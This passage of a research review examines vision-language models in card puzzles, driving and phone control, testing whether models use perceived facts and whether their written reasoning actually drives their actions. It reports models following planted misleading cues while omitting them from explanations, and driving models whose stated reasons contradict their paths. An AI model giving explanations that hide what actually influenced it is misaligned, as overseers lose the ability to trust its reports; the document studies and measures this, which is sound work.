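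Formatting may account for some of the description's benefit. The full prompt also told models how to lay out their answers, and in this comparison the researchers counted unreadable answers as wrong. On physical changes, 34% of answers were unreadable with the two stages alone, compared with 13% with the full prompt. The extra instructions could also lower scores. On drawing and craft scenes, models scored 79.2% with just the two stages and 42.9% with the full prompt.

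In normal use, nobody supplies the right distinction, because someone would have to look at the photograph first to choose it. When the three models had to choose it themselves, they were correct 35.0% to 61.7% of the time, depending on the model and activity. Their final scores were almost the same as with general SRT.

These results don't cleanly separate failing to use a fact from failing to see it. A hint about contact between a tool and an object also directs the model where to look, so it may reveal a detail the model had missed. Still, models did much better when someone else had worked out which detail mattered, which a model has to do itself to justify an action.

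### Choosing cards when every fact is readable

In Dai, Wang and Xie (2026), in *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer*, perception is easy by design. Each puzzle shows a grid of cards, and each card gives an item's cost, weight, value, colour, type and list of compatible items. In all but the smallest puzzles, the model has to choose three items that

- stay within a cost budget and a weight budget
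- include a required colour
- don't include too many items of one type
- are all compatible with one another.

Each grid size (two, four, six and eight cards) has 400 puzzles, and every puzzle has exactly one valid answer. An eight-card puzzle has 56 possible sets of three, so a random guess would be right about 1.8% of the time.

Gemma-3-27B read every field correctly when shown the cards one at a time, but it chose the valid set in only 19.75% of the eight-card puzzles.

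A card on its own is easier to read than a card in a crowded grid. The researchers therefore asked four smaller models to read each card with the whole grid in view. They then calculated a conditional measure:

conditional validity = puzzles with every fact read correctly and a valid choice / puzzles with every fact read correctly

Qwen2.5-VL-3B read all eight cards correctly in 362 of the 400 eight-card puzzles, and chose the valid set in 21 of those, or 5.8%. InternVL3-8B read all eight correctly in 389 and chose the valid set in 52 of those, or 13.4%. These rates are almost the same as the models' scores on all 400 puzzles (5.75% and 14.0%), so misread cards explain very few of their failures.

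The measure has a gap, though, because the model reads the cards and chooses a set in separate runs. It could read a cost correctly when asked for it and still lose track of it while choosing.

A retrieval test rules out the explanation that the models couldn't find the right cards or return their names in the required form. The researchers described each card in the valid set by its features, such as its cost, and asked the models for the matching cards. On eight-card puzzles, Qwen2.5-VL-7B found the full set 97.5% of the time, compared with 12.25% when it had to work out the set from the rules. Gemma-3-12B scored 97.25% and 12.5%.

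Dropping some of the rules made the puzzles easier, but it also made more sets valid. The table compares four models' scores on eight-card puzzles with the score expected from random guessing, calculated from the average number of valid sets.

| Rules in force | Valid sets out of 56 | Random guessing | Models' scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and type | 36.3 | 65% | 90–96% |
| Cost and weight | 14.9 | 27% | 37–56% |
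| Compatibility | 3.4 | 6% | 12–48% |
| All rules | 1 | 2% | 6–14% |

Even when only one group of rules applied, some models did little better than guessing. The lowest score was about 10 percentage points above guessing on budgets and about 6 points above on compatibility. The models seem to struggle partly because they have to add up costs and compare lists without writing anything down, which is a different weakness from failing to see that a fact matters.

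### The same failure without pictures

When the researchers replaced the card images with text, Gemma-3-27B's score on eight-card puzzles rose only from 19.75% to 33.5%, which was the best text score of the eight models. Qwen2.5-VL-32B rose from 18.5% to 28.25%, while Gemma-3-12B fell from 12.5% to 9.75%. Pictures make the task harder for most models, but much of the shortfall has other causes.

The models had similar trouble finding the cheapest route through a network. Four models read every connection correctly on its own, but found the cheapest route through a network of sixteen connections only 13.25% to 42.5% of the time. With text, the range was 27.75% to 71.25%.

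The clearest evidence that the models had enough information comes from a test in which an ordinary program made the decision. Each model copied the cards into a structured list, and the program searched the list for a valid set. On eight-card puzzles, this raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score from 11.75% to 96.75% and Gemma-3-12B's from 14.0% to 89.5%. The method failed for Gemma-3-4B, which usually left out some cards.

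Having the models write the same list before choosing for themselves didn't help. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 10.5% and Gemma-3-12B scored 10.25%. The most detailed of NoRA's three prompts also requires facts in a fixed layout but, unlike the card list, includes the reasons and links.

Letting a model reason in writing helped much more. On 195 eight-card puzzles, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct scored 5.6% when it could give only its answer and 48.2% when it first worked through the cards and rules. Dai, Wang and Xie take the remaining errors as evidence that explicit reasoning still leaves a sizeable gap.

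The published figures suggest a smaller gap. Only 104 of the 195 responses contained a readable set of items, and 94 of those sets (about 90%) were valid. Most failures were therefore missing or unreadable answers. The model may have failed to answer the hardest puzzles, so 90% is probably too high. Still, the main results come from fairly small open-weight models that had to answer immediately, so they are weak evidence of how often a frontier model would fail if it could reason first.

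The kitchen also differs from the puzzles because a model has to combine only a few facts, rather than search through 56 combinations. But a program can't make the kitchen decision by checking a budget, because someone has to judge how much a risk to the child matters.

### What the models' internal states contain

Dai, Wang and Xie also looked for traces of the valid set inside the models by training simple classifiers, called probes, on a model's internal state just before it began to answer. Some probes predicted whether a particular card belonged to the valid set, and others predicted whether the model's answer would be right.

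The probe scores are AUCs, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. For eight-card puzzles with pictures, the card probes scored 0.685 to 0.729 and the answer probes 0.521 to 0.611. The internal states therefore contained some information about the solution, even though the models usually chose a wrong set. This doesn't mean that the models had worked out the solution, because a cheap card may be more likely to belong to it than an expensive one, and several likely cards can still break the rules together.

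Probes show what information a researcher can extract, but not whether the model uses it. To test what affects the choice, the researchers changed the model's internal states directly. They took puzzles that a model had solved and made one card outside the valid set tempting by changing it to be cheap, light and the right colour. The card remained incompatible with the others, so the valid set didn't change. They kept the puzzles that the model now failed, and copied internal states from the original version of each puzzle into the altered one.

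For Qwen2.5-VL-3B on four-card puzzles, copying the states at the first layer corrected 96% of the 99 failures. Copying states from an unrelated puzzle corrected none. Copying the states at layer 24 (counting from zero) still corrected 88% of the failures, but copying them at layer 27 corrected only 3%.

The early result isn't surprising, because replacing all of the prompt's internal states near the start is almost the same as giving the model the original puzzle. The sharp drop suggests that by layer 27, whatever determined the choice had mostly moved beyond the states the researchers were replacing. Replacing only the states at the image positions worked best early on, while replacing those at the text positions began to help later, which fits with visual information spreading into the text positions as the model processes the prompt.

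These results don't identify the step where a model fails to combine the facts. The test covered only failures caused by a tempting card, and it corrected them by inserting states from a puzzle the model had already solved.

### Perception errors are still common

The card puzzles make reading easy, so they can't show how often models misperceive ordinary scenes. *Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues, 2026) tested four open-weight models on questions that require both recognising something in a photograph and knowing a fact about it. In one example, a model mistook Mukden Palace, which is in Shenyang, for the Forbidden City, and so placed it in Beijing. In another, a model recognised a pale tussock moth but wrongly said that it was native to North America.

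To separate such errors, the researchers first asked the model whether the photograph showed the correct entity, then whether it showed each of three wrong ones. A model had to get all four answers right to count as recognising the entity. If it recognised the entity but got the original question wrong, they asked that question again with the entity's name included.

Recognition failed in 6.4% to 26.4% of examples about plants and animals, and in 9.2% to 22.7% of those about celebrities, landmarks, logos and paintings. These rates may be underestimates, because answering a yes-or-no question that names the entity is easier than identifying it unaided.

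In most failures, the model recognised the entity but still answered wrongly. Usually it also got the question wrong when given the entity's name, which suggests that it didn't know the fact. In another 13.0% to 21.3% of examples across the two sets, it recognised the entity and answered correctly once the question named it, but couldn't answer from the photograph alone. These cases are the most similar to the failures in the card puzzles, because the model didn't connect the entity it recognised with the fact it knew.

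*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence for perception errors. It tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers across the test.

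The 73% share depends partly on how Kelly and colleagues chose the questions. They kept an initial question only if at least one of five models got it wrong in four tries and people would find a failure absurd. The share also reflects the type of question, which isn't always the cause of the error. For example, a model could see the steam on every mug and still count the wrong ones.

*HumanSightBench* (2026) also found consistent weaknesses, using 2,876 visual questions that are easy for people. Its designers removed ambiguous questions so that errors would be less likely to come from misunderstanding the task, as they may have in the question about the car.

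The two bodies of evidence may be more compatible than they seem. Kelly and colleagues found that extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text and symbols, but in the card puzzles, written reasoning raised one model's score more than eightfold. As models reason for longer, failures to combine facts may become rarer, leaving perception errors as a larger share of mistakes.

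Researchers could use the conditional measure to test this on everyday scenes. They could ask a model about the steam, the child and everyone's hands, then count how often it gives bad advice after answering every question correctly.

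## Whether the cited evidence moves the action

A model that cites steam when giving advice about a pot might have given the same advice if the pot were cold. To find out whether a cited fact affected the action, researchers have to change something and see whether the action changes.

To test whether the cited evidence affects the action, researchers hide the image, remove the object the model cited, rewrite the reason it gave, or plant a misleading hint and check whether the model mentions it. Much of this work uses driving models, because a planned path is a list of positions and researchers can measure how far each change shifts it.

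### Hiding the image, and showing it twice

The simplest test is to replace the image with a blank one and see whether the action changes. A change suggests that the image matters, but some models also change their answer when given the same input twice.

To separate the two effects, de Curtò, Plasencia and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Grounding in Zero-Shot Vision–Language Control*, gave VLMs an overhead picture of a road and had them choose between going straight, slowing, stopping, moving left and moving right. The models had no training for the task. Five of them ran on remote servers, where answers can vary even at the setting meant to keep them the same. Each of these five saw 144 pictures under eight conditions, including a plain grey image, random coloured pixels, no image, a picture from another scene, and the original picture a second time.

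The repeat gives a baseline to subtract:

adjusted image dependence = share of actions that change with a grey image − share that change with the same image

Kimi-K3, a model from the Chinese lab Moonshot, changed its action on 77.1% of the pictures when they were turned grey and on 79.2% when it saw the same pictures again unchanged, so its adjusted score was −0.021. On the unchanged pictures, it repeated its action about as often as it would have by picking among five actions at random. A standard statistical test nevertheless found a highly significant effect from turning the pictures grey (p < 0.0001).

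De Curtò and colleagues conclude from this that Kimi-K3 is a random policy with respect to the image, which may slightly overstate the result. A noisy model can still choose one action more often for a grey image and another more often for a road, and the significance test suggests that the mix of actions did differ between conditions. In a run half an hour earlier, the adjusted score was 0.160. Still, the repeat rules out treating each changed action as evidence that the model used the image.

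A perfect adjusted score can also mislead. MiniCPM-V-4.5 scored 1.000 because it always gave the same answer to the same picture and a different one to a grey image. Yet it chose to slow down in 142 of the 144 real pictures, whatever the traffic. Its action evidently depended on whether the image showed a road or was plain grey, but very little on what was on the road.

The distance to the vehicle ahead affected which action Qwen2.5-VL-72B chose, but the side on which there was room did not. The median distance was 5.0 metres when it chose to stop, 26.8 metres when it chose to slow down and 33.2 metres when it chose to move left. When the researchers mirrored the pictures, none of its 50 decisions to move left became a decision to move right, and it never chose right under any condition.

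Measuring how well the models drove wouldn't have revealed any of this. In the same simulator, a policy that always slowed down, whatever the traffic, travelled farther (514 metres against 445) and crashed less often (3.1% of runs against 37.5%) than a scripted controller that knew where every vehicle was.

### Removing the object the model cited

Hiding the whole image can't show which visible fact affected the action. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) removed only the object that a driving model had named in its explanation. They tested AutoVLA and NVIDIA's Alpamayo R1 and Alpamayo 1.5, all of which write an explanation and then output a path.

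The researchers identified the object mentioned in the explanation, such as a stopped truck. Software outlined it in every frame and camera view, and people corrected the outlines. An image-editing model then replaced the object with plausible background and removed its shadows and reflections. The researchers discarded scenes where remaining traces could reveal the object, such as a red glow from a car's tail lights. This left 157 objects for Alpamayo-1.5, 164 for Alpamayo-R1 and 104 for AutoVLA.

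When the models ran again on the edited images, none of the new explanations treated the erased object as present. This is encouraging, but it is a minimal requirement, since citing an erased truck would be a hallucination.

The paths didn't always follow the new explanations. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5 had planned to nudge right because a truck was blocking the left of its lane. Without the truck, its explanation changed to nudging left because a vehicle was entering from the right, but its path stayed almost the same. Manalu and colleagues give examples of this mismatch but no rate, so it is hard to tell how common it is.

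Even if the path doesn't change, the truck may have influenced the original one. The models also receive the car's recent motion, which the researchers didn't edit. If the car has already begun to brake for a pedestrian, erasing the pedestrian from the images doesn't remove the braking from the motion data. Removing the pedestrian also should not change the action if there is another reason for it, such as a red light.

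A changed path is more informative because it shows that the object affected the action. But the explanation needn't have played a part in that effect. The model uses the image to produce both the explanation and the action, so both can change without one influencing the other.

*Lost in Fog* (2026) reports a strong link between Alpamayo-R1's explanations and its path. When disturbances to the sensors changed the model's explanation, its path moved 21.8 metres on average, compared with 4.1 metres when the explanation stayed the same. A severe disturbance could easily alter both, so the figures don't show that the new explanation moved the path. To test that, researchers have to keep the image fixed and change the explanation.

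### Rewriting the stated reason

Manalu and colleagues did this by stopping each model after it wrote its explanation, replacing the text, and letting the model go on to produce a path. They added a fourth model, ORION, and used five edits.

| Edit | What replaces the original text | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Delete | Nothing | An empty explanation |
| Filler | Meaningless symbols of the same length | A row of full stops |
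| Mistake | A language model's rewrite with a different decision | "Nudge left" because a truck blocks the right becomes "nudge right" because it blocks the left |
| Negate | A fixed sentence denying the decision | Stopping for a pedestrian becomes carrying on because the way is clear |
| Swap | A decision from another scene | Slowing for speed bumps becomes accelerating to keep up with the car ahead |

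A model might react to any change in wording, even one that leaves the meaning alone. The researchers therefore also gave it a paraphrase of its own explanation and subtracted the effect:

effect of an edit = distance(path after edit, original path) − distance(path after paraphrase, original path)

The distance is the average gap between matching points on the two paths. A paraphrase serves as the baseline for text edits, as the repeated picture does for image edits. If a text edit moves the path by 0.9 metres and a paraphrase moves it by 0.3, the effect is 0.6 metres.

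The next table gives the average effects in metres. The tests used 799 recorded driving scenes from the DriveLM collection and 349 from PhysicalAI-AV. The last column shows how far the path moved when the researchers blanked the cameras.

| Model and scenes | Delete | Filler | Swap | Mistake | Negate | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.450 | 0.393 | 0.012 | 0.196 | 0.016 | 2.37 |
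| ORION, DriveLM | 0.178 | 0.194 | 0.022 | −0.018 | 0.107 | 2.41 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.667 | 0.440 | 0.112 | 0.261 | 0.037 | 2.58 |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.219 | 0.027 | 0.070 | 0.483 | 0.101 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.005 | 0.098 | 0.475 | 0.639 | 0.600 | 3.28 |

The actions of AutoVLA and ORION depended on whether there was text in the usual place, but the text's meaning had little effect. On DriveLM, deleting AutoVLA's explanation moved its path by 0.450 metres, while inserting a decision from a different scene moved it by only 0.012 metres.

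Alpamayo-1.5 shows the opposite pattern. All three edits that changed the meaning of its explanation moved its path by roughly half a metre or more, while deleting the explanation had almost no effect. Perhaps the explanation usually repeats what the model would do anyway, so deleting it changes little, but a contradictory explanation can still change the path.

Changing Alpamayo-1.5's reasoning text had at most 19.46% of the effect of blanking the cameras, and Manalu and colleagues describe the link between reasoning and action as weak. But blanking the cameras is a very severe change to compare against. An average shift of 0.639 metres could be a large response to "nudge right", since moving from one side of a lane to the other takes perhaps a metre, but it would be a tiny response to an instruction to stop. A better comparison would be with the path the model would have taken if it had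 fully obeyed the new text.

Distance also doesn't measure direction. After "nudge left" becomes "nudge right", a half-metre shift in the path counts the same whether it is to the left or to the right.

### Changing the fact without changing the decision

A more basic problem for testing cited evidence is that the mistake, negate and swap edits all change the model's decision, and often the fact behind it as well. If the path changes, the cause may be the words "nudge right" rather than the position of the truck.

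An experiment with multiple-choice questions shows how much this can matter. Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond What They Say*, misled a small VLM, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, about 50 recoloured photographs. They then put different texts in front of its answer and recorded how often it chose correctly:

| Text placed before the answer | Correct answers out of 50 |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
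| The model's own misled reasoning | 3 |
| Its reasoning from a run without misleading hints | 30 |
| Only the answer from that run | 38 |
| The reasoning from that run with the answer taken out | 1 |

Replacing bad reasoning with good reasoning that included the answer raised the number of correct answers from 3 to 30. Giving the answer alone raised it even more, while giving the reasoning without the answer hardly helped. The edited reasoning was mostly general strategy, so a description with more relevant visual detail might have helped more. Still, a researcher who had tried only the full replacement could have credited the reasoning with an effect that the answer alone could produce.

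The equivalent kitchen test would leave "ask the adult to move the child" out of the edited text and change only a fact, for example from "steam is rising from the pot" to "the pot is cold and empty". A separate run would change a fact that shouldn't matter, such as the position of the trivet. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of driving models, similarly says that the action should stay the same when irrelevant text changes.

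*When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026) reports that an earlier study corrupted the written reasoning of DeepThinkVLA, a model that controls robot arms, and found that the model's success depended on the names of objects in the text. Scrambling the order of the steps or changing the spatial terms made little difference. A robot like this might respond to the word "child" in its reasoning but not to "at the near edge of the table", even though the child's position creates the danger.

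### Five contradictory reasons for one scene

In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) tried much blunter edits. Their benchmark sorts the visible things in a driving scene by whether they affect the car. In their example, a car approaches a green light with a pedestrian beside the crossing and a parked vehicle on the shoulder. The light is active because it is the reason the car proceeds. The pedestrian is dormant because stepping into the road would change what the car should do. The parked vehicle is a distractor.

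Most of the benchmark consists of 7,285 questions about such scenes, for example whether removing the parked vehicle would change the car's behaviour. The best of 13 models answered 70.6% correctly, compared with 45.8% for random guessing. The correlation between a model's accuracy on the questions and the error in its planned paths was only about −0.1, so models that answered well weren't noticeably better at planning paths.

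To find out why, the researchers took one scene, in which the car accelerates straight through a green light, and replaced four models' reasoning with five incompatible versions. In these versions, a pedestrian was approaching, the light had turned red, or the car was supposed to speed up, turn left or turn right. If the text controlled the path, the five paths should have diverged.

The inserted text had no visible effect on any of the four models when they had the camera images. The researchers then removed the images, the car's recent motion, or both. OpenREAD, a driving model, followed the text once the images were gone. Alpamayo-1.5 didn't follow it even when the text was its only input. The two general-purpose VLMs produced meaningless paths without the images.

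Chembu and colleagues conclude that the two driving models' reasoning does not affect the paths they choose. This conclusion rests on one scene, which is weak evidence, and for Alpamayo-1.5 it conflicts with the rewriting results from 349 scenes. The conflict may be smaller than it looks, because the researchers compared the paths by eye on a plot, where a half-metre shift could be hard to see, and because the average effect across the 349 scenes may come mostly from scenes unlike this one.

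A third set of experiments agrees with the larger study. According to *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026), VLADriveBench intervened on models' reasoning in a driving simulator and found that Alpamayo-1.5's reasoning shapes its actions but ORION's doesn't.

Ignoring a false reason can also be the right response. A driver who sees a green light shouldn't brake because a sentence describes it as red. A model that follows the image over its reasoning when they conflict might still use that reasoning when they agree, so its failure to act on a planted false reason is weak evidence that true reasons have no effect.

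### Comparing what the model writes with what it does

Researchers can also compare the model's action with its explanation, without any intervention, to catch explanations that describe the wrong action.

Manalu and colleagues took the scenes in which a model had written that it would move left or right, and checked whether its path ended on that side. AutoVLA's path matched in 187 of 202 DriveLM scenes. Alpamayo-1.5's matched in 71 of 155, or 46%, which is no better than chance. Alpamayo-R1 did about as badly, matching in 59 of 121.

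Road curvature could account for part of this. The researchers used the sideways position of the path's end point, apparently without correcting for the shape of the road. Alpamayo-1.5 plans 6.4 seconds ahead, which is 64 metres at 36 kilometres an hour. On a right-hand bend with a radius of 500 metres, a car that stays in its lane ends up about 64² / (2 × 500) = 4.1 metres to the right of its initial heading. If the model writes "nudge left" and moves half a metre left within its lane, the path still ends 3.6 metres to the right, and the check records a contradiction.

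Road curvature is less likely to hide full lane changes. Lanes are about 3.5 metres wide, so changes to the left and to the right should end about 7 metres apart. Bends in both directions should roughly cancel out over many scenes. For Alpamayo-1.5, however, the typical end points for "left" and "right" differed by only 0.01 metres. Either most of the stated moves were small nudges or the model often failed to make them.

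To deal with this problem, Yu and colleagues measured paths against the lanes on a map. When they also gave these measurements to four language models that judged consistency, the models' F1 scores for spotting mismatches rose from 0.56–0.62 to 0.65–0.82.

Human annotators in the same study found Alpamayo-1.5's path consistent with its reasoning in 74 of 100 cases. That is much higher than 46%, but the two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 100 cases include slowing, stopping and keeping in lane, and exclude another 50 in which the reasoning was unreliable. In most of those 50, the reasoning misdescribed the scene. In one, the model planned to keep its distance from a vehicle "directly ahead in our lane" that was in the next lane. Scoring the 155 left-or-right scenes against the lanes would show how much of the apparent contradiction remains.

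Mismatches are worth catching whatever their cause, because in the same 100 cases, 27% of the inconsistent paths were unsafe, compared with 3% of the consistent ones.

A match between text and path doesn't show that the text influenced the path. AutoVLA had the best agreement of the models tested, yet its path barely changed when the researchers swapped in a different decision. It also receives a driving instruction as input, so if the instruction is to turn left, the explanation and the path can both follow it independently. The same limit applies to automatic consistency checks, including Pinocchio, the critic that Foutter and colleagues use in training.

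### Agents that operate phones

The same comparison works for models that operate a phone by tapping and typing. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Say One Thing, Do Another?*, tested six such agents on three sets of recorded tasks. At each step, the agent writes its reasoning and then acts. The researchers worked out which action the reasoning implied and compared both with the correct action. This separates two kinds of mismatch:

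- **Execution gap:** the reasoning implies the right action, but the agent does something else.
- **Reasoning gap:** the agent does the right thing, but its reasoning implies something else.

The execution gap was larger than the reasoning gap in 14 of the 18 combinations of agent and task set. It reached 21.75% of steps for GUI-Owl-7B on a set of Chinese apps. The reasoning gap is more relevant here, because it covers steps where the agent chooses the correct action but gives the wrong reasons for it. This gap was largest on the AITZ task set, at 9.38% for AgentCPM-GUI-8B and 10.57% for a version of UI-TARS.

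Scorer errors could account for a good deal of this. The scorer was AgentCPM-GUI-8B, one of the agents tested, which inferred the action implied by each piece of reasoning. On samples where two people agreed on the right label, it was correct between 77% (on AITZ) and 94% of the time. An error rate above 20% could produce many false gaps. The scorer also saw the screen, so it might supply a sensible action that the reasoning didn't imply, which would hide some true gaps.

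A published example shows a different problem. An agent looking for podcasts in a news app writes that it will tap the back button in the top left corner, but presses the phone's own back key instead. Pressing the key was correct, so the researchers count this as the right action with the wrong reasoning, though most people would call it the same decision carried out another way.

Dong and colleagues compared outputs without changing anything, so their figures show disagreement but not whether the reasoning guided the agent. *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026) sets a stricter standard for phone agents. It requires the action to match the stated intention and the response to depend on what is on the screen, and checking that dependence takes an intervention.

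### Planting a misleading cue

The interventions so far test whether something the model mentioned affected its action. Researchers can also add something that certainly affects the answer and check whether the model mentions it.

Rahimiakbar and colleagues used simple pictures of coloured shapes. In one, Qwen2.5-VL-7B correctly identified an eight-sided shape as purple. The researchers then left the shape purple but added either a written hint or marks on the image that pointed to "red". In both cases the model answered "red" and described the shape as red, without mentioning the hint or the marks.

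They repeated this on 50 scenes that the model had answered correctly without cues.

| | Marks on the image | Marks and a written hint |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the suggested wrong answer | 44 of 50 | 49 of 50 |
| Chose it and mentioned no cue | 40 of 50 | 6 of 50 |

The second row suggests that adding the written hint made the model far more open about what had influenced it, but no harder to mislead. The rise from 44 to 49 could be chance, given the number of comparisons in the study, while the fall from 40 to 6 is far too large for that.

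The model's explanations did not mention the marks much more often when the written hint was also present. With the marks alone, 40 of the 44 explanations for wrong answers left them out. With both cues, 41 of 49 did, including 35 that mentioned only the hint and 6 that mentioned neither cue. Almost all of the apparent increase in explanations that acknowledged a cue came from mentions of the hint. The model may not have recognized the marks, since nobody asked it to identify them.

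A model can also mention a cue and still follow it. With both cues present, Qwen3.5-9B mentioned at least one in all 48 of its scenes but chose the suggested wrong answer in 24. Counting mentions would therefore give it a perfect score for openness.

Asking the model for evidence first did not reliably prevent wrong answers. On 40 scenes with shapes, a prompt that asked the model to give visual evidence and acknowledge any cues reduced the cases where it failed to mention a cue from 6 to 0, but the model chose the wrong answer 39 times with either prompt. On 65 recoloured photographs, the same prompt increased the number of wrong answers from 54 to 62.

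These were small models, but a newer commercial one, listed as gpt-6-luna, also followed the misleading cues in 19 of 22 questions about art style and visual similarity, and never mentioned them. But it didn't follow them once on 48 recoloured photographs. Because results differ this much between tasks, a result from coloured shapes can't be assumed to hold for advice about a kitchen. Testing that would mean adding a cue to the kitchen image, such as a caption that recommends putting the pot down, and checking whether the model changes its advice and whether it cites the caption or the steam.

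### What each intervention can prove

| Intervention | What it can prove | What it can't prove |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding the image, with repeats | The action depends on the image by more than random variation | Which visible fact made the difference |
| Removing the cited object | The object's presence affects the action | That the effect passed through the stated reason, or, if nothing changes, that the object never mattered |
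| Rewriting the reason | The text is able to move the action | That the model's own text normally does so, or that the cited fact rather than the stated decision had the effect |
| Planting a cue | An explanation is incomplete, if the cue changes the answer and the model doesn't mention it | That a model which mentions a cue has resisted it, or that its explanations are complete when nobody plants one |

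For the hot pot, a convincing test would combine several of these. Researchers could make one version of the video in which the pot is plainly cold, one without the child, and one without the trivet, then run the model several times on each version and on the original. If the model relies on the danger of scalding, it should stop asking for help when the pot is cold or the child is gone, but keep asking when only the trivet is missing. The researchers would still have to judge whether the cited fact is a good reason for the action.

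## Training models to act on the evidence they cite

Reinforcement learning can improve a driving model's paths without improving its explanations. In this kind of training, a model produces several outputs for the same scene, a reward function scores each one, and the model becomes more likely to produce outputs like the high-scoring ones. Foutter and colleagues compared Alpamayo-1.5 before and after such training on 200 driving samples. For each sample, they judged whether the explanation had improved, worsened or done neither, and separately measured the error in the path. The path often improved when the explanation did not.

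*WorkDrive* (2026), which deals with driving through roadworks, already rewards a model when the manoeuvre it declares matches the curve of its path. Foutter and colleagues consider this kind of agreement necessary but not enough, because a model can declare the right manoeuvre for reasons unrelated to the scene. They therefore built a reward that covers every step from the image to the path.

### Five pairs to check

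Their driving model answers in a fixed order. It describes the scene, justifies what it is about to do, names a manoeuvre from a closed list (such as "yield" or "lane change left"), and gives 24 positions for the car over the next six seconds. A second model, Pinocchio, acts as the critic and checks five pairs of these elements. The table uses the earlier example of a fallen tree blocking the lane, and the failures in it are invented.

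| Pair | What should hold | A failure |
|---|---|---|
| Image and scene description | The description is true of the image | It reports a stopped truck and no tree |
| Scene description and justification | The justification rests on the described scene | It relies on a cyclist who isn't in the description |
| Justification and manoeuvre | The manoeuvre is the one argued for | It argues for changing lanes, but the manoeuvre is "lane keeping" |
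| Manoeuvre and path | The path carries out the manoeuvre | The manoeuvre is "lane change left", but the path runs straight on |
| Justification and path | The path does what the justification claims | It says the car will slow down, but the path speeds up |

The last pair is not redundant, because a manoeuvre label is coarse. A path can count as a lane change even if the justification required slowing down first and the vehicle doesn't slow down.

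### Teaching the critic with corrupted examples

A critic needs to see broken reasoning as well as sound reasoning. Foutter and colleagues assembled 40,000 examples in four equal groups:

- explanations that Google's Gemini wrote for recorded drives, most of them presumably consistent
- the driving model's own outputs from before reinforcement learning
- examples in which one element, such as the justification, came from a different drive
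- examples in which Gemini had rewritten one element to create a single inconsistency.

The rewritten examples are the subtlest. Gemini might change a crossing vehicle to a parked one, which removes the reason for yielding, or argue confidently for a different manoeuvre. Its instructions prohibited contradictions that a critic could catch by matching keywords.

Gemini 3.1 Pro then labelled each pair in each example as consistent or inconsistent. Four people also labelled 100 of these examples. Excluding ties, Gemini agreed with the majority of them 87% to 95% of the time, depending on the pair. The people agreed with each other least on the first two pairs, which depend on what is in the scene.

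The researchers trained Pinocchio, a small VLM with about 4 billion parameters, to reproduce these labels. On 250 held-out annotations, its overall balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on consistent and inconsistent cases) was 0.87. It scored lowest on the same two pairs, at 0.81 and 0.78, and highest on whether the justification matched the manoeuvre, at 0.94.

The labels for the second pair don't quite measure what the table describes. Gemini was told to ignore the scene description and mark the justification as inconsistent if it mentioned something absent from the image. For the third pair, Gemini was told to object only if the justification plainly contradicted the manoeuvre. Neither instruction required Gemini to judge whether the cited fact is a good reason for the manoeuvre.

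A model could describe the tree correctly, then say it is changing lanes because there is a petrol station on the left. The station is in the image, the stated intention matches the manoeuvre, and the path changes lanes. This is the same mistake as in the trivet example, but it could pass all five checks under the instructions as written.

### Turning the verdicts into a reward

For each pair, Pinocchio gives a probability between 0 and 1 that the two elements are consistent. The probabilities are multiplied together:

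consistency = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅

One broken link therefore pulls down the whole score. If four pairs score 0.95 and the fifth scores 0.05, their average is still 0.77 but their product is 0.04. The reward uses the logarithm of the product, which is the same as adding up the five logarithms:

reward = −path error + log(consistency) + format score

The path error is the average distance in metres from the recorded path. The format score is +1 for a well-formed answer and −10 for any other. Since the three terms have equal weight, dropping one pair from 0.95 to 0.05 lowers the total score as much as adding about 2.9 metres to the path error.

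Foutter and colleagues call consistency on all five pairs necessary but not sufficient for faithful reasoning. If the model writes "stop" and its path accelerates, the written decision can't have determined the path. But a model can pass every check without using its text, by working out the path from the image and separately learning to write an explanation that fits.

Whether passing the first check is necessary for faithfulness depends on what faithfulness includes. If a model detects a pedestrian who isn't there and brakes, an explanation that cites the pedestrian is accurate about why the model braked, but it fails the first check. Foutter and colleagues count this as a failure because they also want the reasoning to be grounded in the scene.

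### What the training changed

The researchers trained on about 100,000 driving scenarios from the United States and tested on about 20,000 from Germany. The table compares the model before reinforcement learning with three versions trained on different rewards. The "general judge" is an off-the-shelf VLM that scored each answer from 0 to 5 by comparing it with a reference answer.

| | Before | Path error only | General judge | Pinocchio |
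|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image and scene description | 48.0% | 51.7% | 76.9% | 69.2% |
| Scene description and justification | 68.5% | 72.7% | 89.9% | 86.4% |
| Justification and manoeuvre | 95.1% | 95.5% | 97.4% | 97.3% |
| Manoeuvre and path | 60.1% | 73.6% | 78.3% | 82.5% |
| Justification and path | 43.2% | 59.1% | 64.8% | 71.1% |
| All five consistent | 27.7% | 43.4% | 57.5% | 61.4% |
| Path error | 6.117 m | 4.169 m | 4.282 m | 4.324 m |

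The headline gains of 4% and 18% are percentage-point differences in the "all five" row. The first compares Pinocchio with the version trained with the general judge, and the second compares it with the version trained only on path error. On American scenes held out from training, Pinocchio's lead over the general-judge version shrank to 2.4 points. Foutter and colleagues put the increase in path error at about 5%, although the German figures in the table differ by only 3.7%.

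Pinocchio did better on the pairs that involve the path, while the general judge did better on the two that require looking at the scene. Foutter and colleagues point out that Pinocchio is least accurate on those two pairs, so its mistakes carried over into the reward. The general judge also had a reference description of each scene, so it could compare two texts, while Pinocchio had to rely on the image. Giving Pinocchio the same reference might close the gap.

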